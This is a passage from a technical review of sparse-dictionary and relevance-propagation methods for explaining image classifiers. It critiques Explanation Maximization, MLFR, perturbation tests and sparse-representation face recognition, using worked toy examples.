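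For a 4 that the network classified correctly, the selected atoms show a horizontal line through the centre and a vertical one. For a boot, the atoms with the largest coefficients show the overall shape of a shoe, and the others show the heel and the neck. Both sets would make sense to someone asking why the pictures are a 4 and a boot. According to the captions, the highlighted parts also appear to be essential to the Oracle's decision. The examples cannot support this stronger claim, because the same five atoms would describe the boot well even without a classifier.

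A large dictionary can also contain several versions of the same part. In the explanation of a 5, two of the five atoms show the same curve on the right. Such near-duplicates can split a part's weight between them, so that each looks less important than the part is. In the journal version, the group therefore clustered the 200 atoms by Euclidean distance using *k-medoids*, which represents each cluster by one of its own members, and kept only the 25 representatives. Over ten random inputs, the mean distance between the atoms in an explanation rose from 2.3 ± 0.1 to 2.8 ± 0.2.

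This is the only quantitative result about the explanations in the two papers, and it is weak because clustering by distance would be expected to increase the distances. The measure also mixes differences in shape with differences in brightness, so a bright stroke and a faint copy of it can be far apart. Clustering does not remove atoms that are combinations of other atoms, a problem that the 2019 paper had raised as well. On the 3 by 3 grid, the rows and columns are all at least 2 apart, but the three rows still add up to the same picture as the three columns. The group's own analysis of variance implies that 25 atoms must leave at least 5% of the variance unexplained, but the group does not report how much worse the reconstructions became.

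### Why a 4 and not a 9

A person who asks why the classifier labelled a picture "4" may want to know why the label was not "9". To answer such contrastive questions, Apicella and colleagues take the class that the Oracle gives the highest probability for the picture, along with one or more runners-up. They run the same search for each class, looking for a code that stays close to the picture and gets a high probability for that class. The figures show the predicted class's atoms in red and the rival's in blue so that the user can compare them.

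For the 4, the red atoms show a horizontal line crossing a vertical one. The blue atoms, selected for the class "9", are more varied and include another horizontal line at the top, which would help close the 4 into the loop of a 9. The group concludes that the picture is not a 9 because its upper part has no closed circle. In another example, they ask why a T-shirt is not a jumper. One red atom shows short sleeves, and one blue atom shows long ones.

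Most people would name the sleeves as the difference between a jumper and a T-shirt, which makes the explanation persuasive but hard to test by eye. If the network told the two apart only by the number of lit pixels, the search for "jumper" could still select long sleeves, because they add lit pixels, and the figure might look much the same.

The blue atoms are also a mixture, because the search for the rival class gains by staying close to the original picture and so can select parts the picture already has as well as parts it lacks. When the group compares a sneaker with the class "sandal", the two sets have the same leading atoms in a different order. When they compare a boot with the class "jumper", the sets have no atoms in common, which they take as a sign that the objects are very different. But both searches were supposed to reconstruct the same boot. If none of the boot's main atoms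 appeared in the search for "jumper", the reconstruction term must have had little effect there, and the result was closer to a generic jumper than to an altered boot.

### A large coefficient without any influence

Apicella and colleagues treat each coefficient as a measure of how important its atom is to the Oracle's answer. But in the T on the 3 by 3 grid, $x = 3r_1 + 1c_2$, the bar had the larger coefficient and no effect on a classifier that read only the bottom centre pixel. A similar classifier could add the two lower pixels of the middle column to get $s$ and return $\sigma(s - 1)$ as the probability of the class "stem", where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. For the T, $s = 2$ and the probability is 0.73. Subtracting the bar leaves it at 0.73, while subtracting the stem lowers it to 0.27.

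Unlike plain sparse coding, Explanation Maximization has a probability term, which might correct the ranking. To see whether it does, consider how the log-probability changes with the coefficient of atom $v_i$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h_i} \log \Pr(\hat c \mid Vh) = v_i^\top g ,$$

where $g$ lists the slope of the log-probability at each pixel. For the bar this is exactly zero, because the bar does not touch either of the pixels that the classifier reads. The probability term therefore exerts no pull on the bar's coefficient in either direction. The other terms set it, and a coefficient near 3 gives the best reconstruction.

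The term does raise the stem's coefficient. Suppose that the sparsity requirement has already reduced the code to a weight $a$ on the bar and a weight $b$ on the stem. The search then maximizes

$$\log \sigma(2b - 1) - \lambda_1 \left[\, 2(a-3)^2 + (a+b-4)^2 + 2(b-1)^2 \,\right].$$

The table gives the solutions for two values of $\lambda_1$, followed by a contrastive search for the class "no stem", whose probability is one minus that of "stem".

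| Target class | $\lambda_1$ | Bar | Stem | Probability of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stem | 0.5 | 2.95 | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| stem | 0.0045 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.98 |
| no stem | 0.5 | 3.14 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, the bar still has by far the larger coefficient. The stem correctly ranks above the bar only when $\lambda_1$ falls below about 0.0045. By then the code no longer describes the image accurately, because the stem in the reconstruction is two and a half times as bright as the one in the picture.

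The correction is even smaller when the classifier is confident. In this example, the upward pull on the stem is proportional to one minus the probability, so it is about 27 times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.73. The same happens with networks that compute their class probabilities with softmax. LeNet-5 was right on almost 99% of the test digits and was probably very confident about most of them. For such digits, the last rounds of the search would be little more than sparse coding of the picture.

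The probability term can have more effect when the code is limited to a few atoms. If only one atom is allowed, the bar reconstructs the T much better than the stem does, with a squared error of 2.7 against 24. But a picture of the bar alone has a probability of only 0.27. The search chooses the stem if $\lambda_1$ is below about 0.06, and the bar otherwise. So the term can cause an influential atom to be included in the explanation, even though it is a poor way to rank the atoms already included.

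Some evidence from larger networks suggests that a term of this kind helps keep what the classifier needs. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) factorized a network's activations instead of pixels, and added a penalty for any change in the class probabilities when the reconstruction replaced the original. Their penalty shapes both the dictionary and the codes, whereas Explanation Maximization works with a fixed dictionary. On reconstructions of images that the network had classified correctly, the network kept the right label for every class when the penalty was used, while an earlier method without it kept the right label for only 40% of the pictures of trains. Bhusal and colleagues still measured the atoms' importance in a separate step, by how much the output varied when the atoms' weights varied, instead of reading it from the coefficients.

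The log-probability of a class can rise because its own score rises or because the scores of other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) maximizes the raw class score for this reason when generating a typical picture of a class. In Explanation Maximization, a sleeve might enter the explanation of "shirt" because it raises the "shirt" score or because it lowers the "bag" score. Either could be a real reason for the decision, but the figure looks the same in both cases.

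The size of a coefficient also depends on how the dictionary stores the atom. If it stored the stem at a quarter of its brightness, the exact code would give the stem a coefficient of 4 and rank it above the bar, although neither the picture nor the classifier had changed. Hoyer's algorithm fixes the overall size of each atom's coefficients across the training images but lets the atoms differ in length. Apicella and colleagues apparently did not rescale the atoms to length one afterwards, because they report distances above 1.41, the maximum between two non-negative atoms of length one. Multiplying each coefficient by the length of its atom would remove this problem, but the bar would still come first in the T.

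In other methods too, a concept's coefficient may not match its influence on the decision. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a classifier whose decision depends on the value of each concept in an image multiplied by a learned weight. Ranking the concepts by value alone was the best way to pick out those that were in the image according to its labels. When the ranking also took the weights into account, the top concept was present in only about 55% of the correctly classified images. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, similarly describes how atoms with clear descriptions in sparse autoencoders may have weak or unexpected effects on the output.

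### What a contrast can add

The contrastive search on the T is more informative than the search for "stem" alone. The stem's coefficient falls by about half between the two searches, from 1.16 to 0.59, while the bar's rises by only 6%. The order of the atoms doesn't show this difference, because both searches put the bar first. The bar's coefficient rises because the bar shares the top centre pixel with the stem and makes up for some of the light that the stem loses there. The rival class starts with a low probability, so the probability term has a much stronger effect than in the search for the class the classifier already favours. Changes in the coefficients between searches are therefore a better guide to influence than the coefficients themselves. Apicella and colleagues display the coefficients above the atoms but compare the atoms mainly by eye.

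The code for "no stem" also fails to change the decision, since the probability of that class only reaches 0.45. The objective does not require a higher probability. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had already defined contrastive explanations by whether the decision changes. For a given picture, its method looks for the smallest addition that makes the network predict another class, and for the smallest part of the picture that gets the original label by itself. In one MNIST example, a short horizontal line at the top turns a 3 into a 5. These additions are loose groups of pixels that do not come from a shared dictionary, so they lack the recurring parts that atoms offer. But one could easily apply the test to atoms by adding the top line to the 4 and checking whether LeNet-5 then classifies it as a 9.

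In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) divide the difference between the network's raw scores for two classes among the atoms of a dictionary, giving each atom a positive or negative share. In the T example, the bar's share would be zero. Their atoms come from the activations of a large image network. They checked the shares by deleting atoms for 202 pairs of ImageNet classes. Removing the two top-ranked atoms moved the score difference in the predicted direction by more than removing random atoms did. Their ranking's advantage over the usual one, which ranks atoms by importance to one class, was clearest for atoms that favoured the rival class.

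### One dictionary per class, or one for all

In the 2019 paper, Apicella and colleagues learned a single dictionary for all ten digits. Clothing is more complex, so for Fashion-MNIST they learned a separate dictionary for each class. They acknowledge that this may produce narrow dictionaries but do not consider it a problem for explanation.

A separate dictionary for boots can represent heels and shafts in more detail than one that also has to cover shirts and bags, because all its atoms are available for boots. However, it also limits what the explanation can contain. If the network mislabels a sneaker as a boot and the boot dictionary is used to explain that answer, the five atoms with the largest coefficients will be pieces of boots, because every atom comes from pictures of boots. They will look like good reasons for the wrong label, and the only warning would be a poor match between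 the weighted sum and the picture. Mistakes are among the cases where people most need an explanation, so this is a more serious limitation than the 2019 paper acknowledges.

Separate dictionaries would be even worse for contrastive questions. A dictionary learned only from T-shirts would contain short sleeves and one learned only from jumpers would contain long ones, so the two explanations would differ in their sleeves whatever the classifier did. The contrastive procedure in the journal version avoids this by using the same dictionary for every search.

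A part that is typical of a class may not distinguish it from similar classes, even when the prediction is correct. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, extracted six atoms per class from a network's activations and illustrated each with a crop from a photograph. The explanations for Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies looked almost identical. The atoms described a more generic dog: when the six malamute crops were joined into one image, the network assigned it a probability of only 0.14 for "Alaskan malamute" and 0.37 for "Eskimo dog". Using atoms chosen to separate malamutes from huskies raised the malamute probability to 0.50. Similarly, Visser and colleagues found that one atom from the beagle dictionary counted strongly in favour of "English foxhound".

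The clothing atoms may also have been less local than the digit atoms. For Fashion-MNIST, Apicella and colleagues got poor atoms when they constrained both the atoms and the coefficients to be sparse, so they constrained only one of the two in each dictionary. Hoyer got whole faces when he trained on face images and constrained only the coefficients. The 2019 paper does not list which garments had which constraint, but the shoe-shaped atoms that lead the boot's explanation in the journal version look more like whole objects than parts.

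### Which pictures the dictionary should come from

A user with only black-box access to a classifier may not have its training data, and must then learn the dictionary from other pictures. Apicella and colleagues call the choice of pictures critical. They expect that it will not matter in some special domains, but that in general the pictures should overlap to some degree with the classifier's training data.

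Other concept-based methods are also sensitive to the choice of images. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compares explanations of the same model built from two different collections of labelled images. The explanations differed greatly with all three methods tested. For the prediction "corn field", "dog" was important in the explanation from one collection but not the other. These methods use labelled concepts instead of learned atoms, but a learned dictionary depends on its images at least as much, because they determine which atoms exist.

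Researchers also disagree about whether the classifier should help form the dictionary. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, argue that it should not, because taking the concepts from the classifier itself risks a "short-circuit" between the classifier and the vocabulary that explains it. Bhusal and colleagues disagree, arguing that a dictionary that ignores the classifier's predictions may miss what the classifier relies on.

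An independent dictionary lets a user compare two classifiers in the same terms, and nobody can tune it to make one of them look sensible. But it may have no atom for a feature that the classifier relies on. If the network uses a texture that NMF discards as minor detail, that texture will end up in the residual, so no explanation made of atoms can show it. A simple precaution would be to report the classifier's probabilities for both the reconstruction and the original picture. A much lower probability for the reconstruction would show that something important was missing. Similar probabilities would be weaker evidence that nothing was missing, because Explanation Maximization searches for codes with a high probability, and the classifier might be responding to the reconstruction for different reasons.

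### No removal test and no user study

Neither the 2019 paper nor the journal version includes a test of whether the selected atoms influenced the decision. Such a test could subtract each atom's contribution from the picture and record how far the probability fell, as in the T example. It would need only one extra query per atom and no access to the network's internals. Neither paper includes a user study, so the claim that people can interpret the atoms rests on the researchers' own reading of the figures. In 2019, Apicella and colleagues said they planned both a quantitative assessment and a test with human subjects.

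In the journal version, Apicella and colleagues call the results encouraging but say that more experiments are necessary. They note that there is no general way to measure the quality of an explanation and no standard criterion for whether an atom is understandable, since what is clear to one person may not be clear to another. Their more modest goal is to show by example that an established algorithm can produce readable atoms. They also wanted to try larger networks and datasets such as ImageNet, but did not yet have the computing power.

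Members of the group were more critical later in 2020, in *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2020). They point out that a method which uses only inputs and outputs may give an explanation unrelated to how the model reached its answer. They add that Explanation Maximization has several settings that can affect its reliability. In their comparison on photographs of facial expressions, it did worse than a new method that uses the network's internal calculations.

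## Facial expressions: tracing the classifier's score back to atoms

Explanation Maximization ranked atoms by their coefficients, which are a poor measure of their influence on the classifier. Later in 2020, Apicella and colleagues tried tracing the classifier's calculations backwards instead of querying it from outside. Their method, *Middle-Level Feature Relevance* (MLFR), divides a network's score for a picture among the atoms in the picture's code. They tested it on photographs of facial expressions, where an atom might be an open mouth or a pair of eyes. The explanations are still local, but the method is no longer black-box because it needs the network's weights and internal activations.

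### From the score to the pixels

MLFR extends *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced as a way to make heatmaps. LRP starts with the score of one class and divides it among the neurons in the layer below. It then divides each neuron's part among the neurons below that, and so on down to the pixels. In the simplest rule, a neuron's part depends on how much it contributed. If neuron $i$ sends $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, whose total input is $z_j$, then $i$ receives

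$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j ,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$. A neuron that supplied 3 units of a total input of 4 gets three quarters of the relevance, and its own relevance is the sum of what it gets from all the neurons above it. The relevances in each layer add up to the class score, except for whatever goes to the neurons' constant terms, or *biases*. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

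### Atoms as one more layer

To get from pixels to atoms, Apicella and colleagues place an extra layer, the *decoder*, in front of the classifier. They first find the picture's code $h$ by sparse coding, without using the classifier. The decoder has one input per atom and one output per pixel. The weights from input $i$ are the pixel values of atom $v_i$, and the biases are the residual $e = x - Vh$. Given the code, the decoder outputs $Vh + e$, which is exactly the original picture. The combined network therefore computes from the code the same score that the classifier gave the original picture. Explanation Maximization instead fed the classifier reconstructions, which it might score differently.

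Applying the proportional rule to this layer gives the relevance of an atom:

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{V_{ji}\, h_i}{x_j}\, R_j .$$

At each pixel $j$, the fraction is the share of the pixel's brightness that comes from atom $i$. The residual gets a share in the same way, with $e_j$ in the numerator. (At a black pixel the fraction divides by zero. Bach and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, at the cost of losing some relevance.)

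The T on the 3 by 3 grid is $x = 3r_1 + 1c_2$. If the classifier's score is the value of the bottom centre pixel, the score is 1, and LRP assigns all of it to that pixel. The column supplies all of the pixel's brightness, so the column atom gets a relevance of 1 and the row atom gets 0, even though the row's coefficient is three times as large. If the classifier instead adds up the top row, the score is 10 and the pixel relevances are 3, 4 and 3. The row atom supplies all of the two outer pixels and three quarters of the middle one, so it gets a relevance of 9 and the column atom gets the remaining 1. Removing either atom lowers the score by that atom's relevance.

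If a network has only linear layers, max-pooling and rectified linear units (which replace negative values with zero), the proportional rule gives each pixel its brightness multiplied by the slope of the score at that pixel, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, point out. The formula for atoms then becomes

$$R(v_i) = h_i \, v_i^\top g ,$$

where $g$ lists the slopes. Explanation Maximization ranked atoms by $h_i$ alone. The second factor measures how strongly the score responds to the atom, and it also removes the dependence on how the dictionary stores the atom, because halving an atom's brightness doubles its coefficient and halves its slope.

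The formula has two limitations. First, an atom's relevance can differ from the effect of removing it when the classifier is not linear. Suppose the score is the amount by which the top centre pixel exceeds 3, or zero if it doesn't. For the T, the score is 1. The row atom gets a relevance of 3, the column atom gets 1, and the threshold accounts for the remaining $-3$. But removing either atom has the same effect, lowering the score to zero.

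Second, an atom with a coefficient of zero always has zero relevance. The explanation therefore cannot show a missing open-mouth atom as evidence against "surprise", although the closed mouth may be why the network chose another label. Heatmaps can sometimes show evidence from absent parts. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used LRP to ask why a handwritten 3 might be a 9. The map marked the gap where a stroke would have closed the loop. The contrastive search with Explanation Maximization could also include absent parts, such as long sleeves for a T-shirt.

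### How structured sparse PCA makes compact atoms

The dictionary for the faces came from a method based on *structured sparse PCA*, which Jenatton, Obozinski and Bach (2009), in *Structured Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, developed to control the shape of atoms as well as their sparsity. Hoyer's sparseness measure ignores where an atom's lit pixels are. Structured sparse PCA favours compact atoms by penalizing groups of pixels:

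$$\Omega(v) = \sum_{G} \|v_G\|_2 ,$$

where $v_G$ contains the atom's values in group $G$. (The full version also weights the pixels within each group.) The groups are half-planes: everything to the left of some vertical line, everything to the right of it, and everything above or below some horizontal line. As with the L1 penalty on single coefficients, each term can push its whole group to exactly zero. Whatever survives after several half-planes have gone to zero is a rectangle. Adding diagonal half-planes allows other convex shapes.

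A 3 by 3 grid has eight such groups. An atom with two lit pixels of value 1 has a penalty of 6.24 if they are neighbours in the top row, and 8 if they are in opposite corners, because the corner pixels together fall in all eight groups and the neighbours in only five. Jenatton and colleagues found that this version did not make the atoms sparse enough. They switched to a sharper penalty, $\left(\sum_G \|v_G\|_2^{1/2}\right)^2$, which makes the penalty for opposite corners 2.06 times that for neighbours, up from 1.28 times.

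The experiment used NMF and structured sparse PCA to learn 36 atoms each from the AR face database, which has 2,600 pictures of 100 people, after reducing the pictures to 38 by 27 pixels. NMF produced sparse atoms with no particular shape, while structured sparse PCA produced compact areas, including the mouth and the eyes. The result still depends on the random start, and a compact area is not always a part of the face. Some atoms came in symmetrical pairs that captured light falling from the left or the right.

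In its original form, the method also allows negative numbers. An atom's share of a pixel's relevance can then be negative or greater than one. If one atom adds 3 to a pixel and another subtracts 2, their shares are 3 and $-2$. Jenatton and colleagues describe a simple way to add the non-negativity constraint, which would make the shares easier to interpret.

### Ten women and seven expressions

The photographs came from JAFFE, a set of 213 pictures of ten Japanese women. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, Lyons (2021) says he and two colleagues made it in 1996 for a study of perception. They asked volunteers to pose happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and a neutral face, without coaching them. Apicella and colleagues chose a small dataset because learning dictionaries from large ones takes a lot of computation. They knew of no standard network for JAFFE, so they trained their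 own, and they report 94% accuracy on a test set.

They do not describe how they divided the pictures into training and test sets, which matters a great deal with only ten people. For a different classifier, *Local Higher-Order Statistics (LHS)* (2015) reports an accuracy of about 96% when the training set included other pictures of the same person, and only 63% to 65% when it did not. If the 94% comes from the easier kind of test, the network may have learned how each of these women smiles, and some of the atoms may describe one woman's face instead of an expression.

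For each photograph, Apicella and colleagues overlay the three most relevant atoms. MLFR highlighted the open mouth and the eyes for "surprise" and the smile for "happy", while the atoms from Explanation Maximization looked more confused. Apicella and colleagues describe the MLFR atoms as what one would expect from an emotion classifier. That is weak evidence of faithfulness because, as Samek and colleagues warn about heatmaps, an explanation should show what the classifier relies on, which need not match human intuition. If the network relied on hairstyles, a faithful explanation would look wrong to people.

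Human observers also often disagree with some of the labels. When Lyons and his colleagues had observers rate the photographs, the highest rating matched the requested expression for 97% of the surprise pictures but only 25% of the fear pictures, which observers more often rated highest for surprise or disgust. This makes it hard to say what the right atoms for "fear" would look like in this dataset.

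### What the perturbation curves measured

Apicella and colleagues also compared the methods with a numerical test that Samek and colleagues had designed for heatmaps. The test replaces regions of the picture with random noise, starting with the region that the explanation ranks first, and records the class score after each step. A good ranking should make the score fall early. The *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC) is the average fall:

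$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle ,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote an average over pictures. Suppose that a score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 as noise replaces three regions. The falls are 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, so the AOPC is 0.5. If the replacements have the same individual effects but happen in the opposite order, the score goes through 0.8 and 0.6 before it reaches 0.1, and the AOPC is only 0.3.

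Samek and colleagues used squares of 9 by 9 pixels, whereas the Naples group treated each atom as one region and replaced its pixels with uniform random noise. They plotted the curves relative to a random ordering. MLFR did better than Explanation Maximization, which supports the claim that it is better at finding the areas of the face the score depends on. This is also the first quantitative evidence about influence in the group's work with dictionaries.

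However, the test measures areas of the picture rather than the atoms themselves. Consider a classifier that returns the top centre pixel of the T. MLFR gives the row atom a relevance of 3 and the column atom 1. Both atoms pass through that pixel, so replacing either atom's region with noise destroys the pixel's whole value, and the test cannot show which atom should come first. Subtracting the row atom's contribution instead would lower the score by 3, and subtracting the column atom's would lower it by 1. Atoms' regions can also differ in size, unlike Samek and colleagues' squares, so a ranking that puts large atoms first can get a steep curve simply by destroying more of the picture.

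Samek and colleagues replaced regions with noise because they wanted to call a region relevant only if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score. A fall in the score shows that something in the region mattered, but not whether it was the mouth's shape, its darkness or its contrast with the skin. Part of the fall may also be the network's response to the noise, which is unlike anything in its training data. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) attributes this weakness to perturbation tests in general.

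The curves also don't show whether access to the classifier's internals was necessary. The comparison includes Explanation Maximization and a random order, but not the simple alternative of subtracting each atom and querying the classifier again.

### Superpixels on photographs

For larger photographs, the group replaced the dictionary with superpixels. They used VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet photos, to classify pictures of animals and vehicles from STL-10, and cut each picture up with the same algorithm that LIME uses. Each superpixel becomes an "atom" that is black everywhere else, with a coefficient of 1. The atoms add up to the exact picture, so there is no residual. Since each pixel belongs to only one superpixel, MLFR here amounts to summing an LRP heatmap within each superpixel.

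MLFR had a higher AOPC than LIME. In a photograph of a Bedlington terrier with several people, MLFR picked out the dog's face. Apicella and colleagues suggest that LIME did worse because it explains a simpler model that approximates the network.

Many LRP rules treat positive and negative contributions separately, and Sixt and colleagues found that several of these produce heatmaps that hardly depend on the network's later layers. With a rule that passes down only positive contributions, VGG16's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one picture were almost identical. This happens because the product of many non-negative matrices sends any vector in nearly the same direction. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) disputes part of the evidence for this kind of failure, arguing that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of a network's activity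 unchanged, so the heatmaps should stay somewhat similar. That does not explain why two classes should get nearly the same map in an intact network.

Atoms and superpixels have the same problem because their relevance comes directly from pixel relevance. If two classes have the same heatmap, they also have the same atom and superpixel rankings. The AOPC would not reveal this, since it tests only the predicted class, and an explanation that always picked the most prominent animal could score well.

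### Relevance that goes to the residual

The residual makes the decoder exact, but it also receives some of the relevance. Bach and colleagues describe biases as absorbing or injecting relevance, and in MLFR the decoder's biases are the parts of the picture that the dictionary does not capture. Their relevance belongs to no atom and does not appear in the figures, which show only the three most relevant atoms.

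Suppose the dictionary for the T contains only the three rows. The best fit gives them weights of $\tfrac{10}{3}$, $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac13$. For the classifier that returns the bottom centre pixel, the bottom row supplies a third of the pixel's brightness and the residual supplies the rest. The bottom row would rank as the most relevant atom, although the T has no bottom row and most of the relevance went to the residual. If a sparser code used only the top row, the residual would get all the relevance.

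Bach and colleagues mention that the relevance of a bias can be redistributed among a neuron's inputs. Doing the same with the residual's relevance here would make the totals add up, but it would credit atoms with details they do not contain. Printing the residual's relevance next to the atoms' would be more informative. If the three atoms received 20% of the score and the residual received 60%, the user would know that the dictionary lacked the atoms needed to explain that decision.

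### Why the follow-up dropped dictionaries

In the follow-up, which appeared in 2021 and in a journal in 2022, Apicella and colleagues kept the decoder but replaced sparse dictionaries with image segments and variational autoencoders. They said that dictionary methods and LIME each tie the user to one kind of feature, and they wanted a framework that could explain the same decision in several ways, depending on what the user needs. They probably also wanted to avoid the computation required to learn dictionaries from large datasets.

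Segments require no training pictures, and the group could arrange them in a hierarchy. They cut each picture at three levels of detail, found the most relevant large segments, and then looked for the most relevant smaller pieces inside them. When VGG16 mislabelled a dog as a poodle, this led to the wig the dog was wearing. The hierarchy also raised the AOPC:

| Method | STL-10 (100 pictures) | Aberdeen faces (50 pictures) |
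|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Segments, one level | 0.598 | 0.571 |
| Segments, hierarchical | 0.732 | 0.661 |

LIME's values are surprisingly low. On the probability scale in the group's plots, 0.042 means that adding noise to LIME's top-ranked segments lowered the class probability by only about four percentage points on average. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the new method's performance as comparable to LIME's.

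A *variational autoencoder* consists of one network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and another that rebuilds the picture from them. The group trained one with ten such numbers on the Aberdeen faces and used it to explain a version of VGG16 that they had adapted to label faces as male or female. Changing the two most relevant numbers appeared to alter properties such as the length and style of the hair. Atoms and segments have difficulty representing such properties, because a change in hairstyle need not stay within a fixed set of pixels. But changing one number can alter the whole picture, so these features are not parts, and the user has to work out what each one means from a row of altered faces. There is also still a residual, which may be large because ten numbers cannot hold much of the detail in a photograph.

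By using segments, the group also gave up a set of parts shared across pictures. A user could check whether a mouth atom is relevant in every "surprise" photograph, but each segment, like a LIME superpixel, belongs to a single photograph. The autoencoder's numbers are shared across pictures, but they describe the whole face.

A network's internal neurons are also the same for every picture. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out that LRP already calculates their relevance before it reaches the pixels, so they can be used to explain a decision without learning a dictionary of pixel patterns.

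## Classifiers that decide from the sparse code itself

The methods described so far explain classifiers already trained on whole pictures. These classifiers can respond to anything in the picture, including the residual, so MLFR had to assign some of the relevance to it. The alternative is to encode the picture first and give the classifier only the code. Details that the dictionary misses then cannot affect the decision, although losing them may make the classifier less accurate.

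### Reading a score off the code

The simplest classifier of this kind is a *linear readout*. It multiplies each coefficient by a learned weight and adds up the results, so the score for class $c$ is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_i w_{ci}\, h_i ,$$

where $b_c$ is a constant. The share of atom $i$ in the score is $w_{ci} h_i$. Suppose a dictionary has three atoms, and a shoe's code and the weights for two classes are as follows:

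| Atom | Coefficient | Weight for "boot" | Share | Weight for "sandal" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heel | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Shaft | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Open toe | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 | | 0.0 |
| Score | | | 1.9 | | 0.8 |

The heel has the largest coefficient, but the shaft has the largest share of the "boot" score. Deleting the shaft from the code lowers that score by exactly 2.0, and deleting both the shaft and the heel lowers it by exactly 3.5. The shares also explain why the classifier chose "boot" over "sandal". The "boot" score is 1.1 higher, and subtracting the "sandal" column of shares from the "boot" column splits that difference into 3.0 for the shaft, 0.9 for the heel, −1.8 for the open toe and −1.0 for the constants.

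As in MLFR, rescaling an atom leaves its share unchanged (provided its weight is rescaled to match), and an atom with a coefficient of zero has a share of zero. But here the weight also shows how the missing atom would have changed the score. For example, each unit of open toe lowers the "boot" score by 1.5.

### Faces as sums of other faces

One early classifier built on sparse codes learned neither weights nor atoms. *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation* (Wright, Yang and colleagues, 2009) identifies people by using the training photographs themselves as the dictionary. The method, *sparse-representation classification* (SRC), has four steps:

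1. Scale each training photograph to length one and make it an atom.
2. Find a sparse code for the new face over the photographs of everybody, using the L1 penalty.
3. For each person $c$, rebuild the face from that person's photographs alone, keeping their coefficients, and compute the residual $\|x - V_c h_c\|_2$.
4. Choose the person with the smallest residual.

In one experiment, Wright and colleagues used half of the 2,414 photographs in the Extended Yale B database, which shows 38 people under varying light. They shrank the pictures to 12 by 10 pixels. For a new picture of the first person, the two largest coefficients belonged to photographs of that person. The method identified 92.1% of the test pictures correctly.

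The few photographs that add up to the new face can be shown to the user as an explanation of SRC's answer. This explanation by example is faithful to the calculation, but because every atom is a whole face, the user cannot tell from it whether the eyes or the chin determined the answer.

A version for disguised faces comes a little closer to finding image parts. It adds one atom for each pixel, so the code can account for a scarf or sunglasses without using anybody's photograph. Displaying these atoms' coefficients as a picture would show which pixels the method treated as disguise. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2012) report in *Collaborative Representation based Classification for Face Recognition* that this version recognized 87.0% of people in sunglasses but only 59.5% of people in scarves.

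In the same work, Zhang and colleagues question whether SRC needs sparsity. They replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty on squared coefficients, which gives nearly every photograph some weight. On the AR faces, with 300 numbers describing each face, the dense code gave 93.7% accuracy and the sparse code 93.3%. With 54 numbers per face, the sparse code was more accurate, at 83.3% against 80.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SRC works mainly because the photographs of all the people are used together to reconstruct the face, so a larger contribution from one person leaves less for the others. If so, the main benefit of sparsity at 300 numbers per face is a readable explanation, since a user can look at five photographs but not at 700.

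That explanation may be misleading when the face belongs to a stranger, because a code that uses mostly one person's photographs would look like convincing evidence for the wrong name. Wright and colleagues encoded an unrelated picture from the internet, found its coefficients spread over many people, and proposed rejecting such pictures. Zhang and colleagues object that the L1 penalty pushes the code to represent the stranger with one person's photographs. When they set a dense method and a sparse method to accept 10% of strangers, the dense method accepted 99.1% of known people in one session and the sparse method accepted 98.0%, a small difference.

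### Letting the labels shape the atoms

*A Brief Summary of Dictionary Learning Based Approach for Classification (revised)* (2012) treats SRC as a forerunner of dictionary learning for classification, even though SRC learns no dictionary. The next step was to train the dictionary and the classifier together. Julien Mairal, Francis Bach and Jean Ponce published one such method, *task-driven dictionary learning*, in 2012. In outline, it solves

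$$\min_{V,\,W} \; \sum_i \ell\big(y_i,\, W h^*(x_i, V)\big) + \tfrac{\nu}{2}\|W\|_F^2 ,$$

where $h^*(x_i, V)$ is the sparse code of picture $x_i$, the matrix $W$ contains the readout weights, and $\ell$ is a penalty for predicting something other than the label $y_i$. Reconstruction error matters only inside the coding step.

To improve the atoms by gradient descent, the method needs to know how the code changes when an atom changes. Coefficients at zero normally stay there under a small change. For the active atoms, collected in $V_A$, the L1 problem has the solution

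$$h_A = (V_A^\top V_A)^{-1}\,(V_A^\top x - \lambda s_A) ,$$

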